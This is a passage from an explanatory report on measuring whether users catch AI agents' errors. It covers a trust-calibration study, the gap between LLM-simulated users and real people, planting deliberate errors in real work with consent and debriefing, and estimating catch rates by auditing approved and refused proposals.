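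Fifteen people used the chatbot for hiring, financial or legal tasks, over 144 recorded steps. Researchers secretly made the chatbot worse 25 times, and in 16 of those cases the user's trust score didn't change. When the chatbot showed only its standard warning to people it had classified as too trusting, their score stayed the same 21 of 26 times.

These results are better evidence about the tool than about its users. The researchers assigned the system's score themselves, starting from its result of 0.925 on a general knowledge test. That was so high that the software classed all 15 people as too distrustful before they had seen any answers. It then flagged a problem with their trust on 103 of the 144 steps. A gap between two averages also can't show which answer a user was wrong to accept. Ding and colleagues conclude that the next version should be measured against known faults and should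 let people choose between options of known quality, which is close to planting errors.

*The Belief Update Gate* (2026) notes that researchers still don't agree on how to measure appropriate reliance over repeated use. Until they do, a designer can plant a few errors in the first week and a few more in the eighth, then compare d′ and c between the two weeks. If c fell while d′ stayed the same, users would have started approving more readings, both right and wrong. If d′ fell, they would have become worse at telling right readings from wrong ones.

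### Simulated users

Many tests of agents have an LLM play the user, which is faster and cheaper than recruiting people. Zhou, Sun and colleagues compared 31 of these simulators with people, using the same agent and the same 165 tasks. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of its conversations with people and in up to 77.8% with simulators. Simulated users complained less when something went wrong and gave more information at the start. For example, 29% of people's messages were short, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's.

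The choice of simulator also affects the measured success rate. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) changed only the model playing the customer, and the agent's success rate ranged from 67.0% to 75.9%. In their tests with people in the United States, the agent succeeded less often with speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE) (39.4%) than with speakers of Standard American English (50.6%). The simulators also matched its results less closely for AAVE speakers.

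Neither study measured how often simulated users catch a wrong confirmation. They may well catch more than people do, because a simulator can check every detail against its instructions and doesn't get bored after many prompts. But a simulator that is too cooperative might accept an error that would annoy a real customer. A team could test this by showing the same planted errors to simulated and real users.

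Until someone has done that, simulated users are best used to test the agent's side of a confirmation, such as whether it asks when it should, stops after a "no", and keeps the details the user accepted. The catch rate has to be measured with people. Zhou, Sun and colleagues suggest a similar division, with simulators for broad comparisons and people for a smaller set of easy and hard tasks.

### Planting errors in real work

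People behave most naturally in their own work, but a planted error can do damage there, so the agent must not carry out the wrong action even if the user approves it. Anthropic's test with coding agents met this condition. The user might still act on the false prompt, for example by phoning a customer to apologise for a refund that never happened, so the software should reveal the test as soon as the user has decided.

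Telling people exactly what to look for would spoil the test. Jones and colleagues instead stated in the consent form that the study involved some deception and promised a full explanation at the end. A company could similarly ask employees if they would accept occasional test prompts over the next three months. Employees may find it hard to refuse their employer, so managers shouldn't see individual results or know who declined. The tests should also exclude urgent work and anything involving patients or other vulnerable people.

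Planted errors also change the trust they are meant to measure. Someone who has just learned that a prompt was a test will check the next few more carefully, and may come to trust a good agent too little. A team can probably use only two or three planted errors per person over several months.

A team that doesn't want to deceive anyone can audit real decisions instead. Suppose users approved 20,000 proposals last month and refused 200. The team asks them about all 200 refusals and a random 1,000 of the approvals, and finds that 150 of the refused proposals and 5 of the sampled approved ones were wrong. At the sampled rate, about 100 of the 20,000 approvals would be wrong, so users caught 150 of about 250 errors, or 60%. Because the estimate is based on only five wrong approvals, the true catch rate could be between about 39% and 82%. Users also have to remember what they wanted, so the team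 should ask within a day or two.
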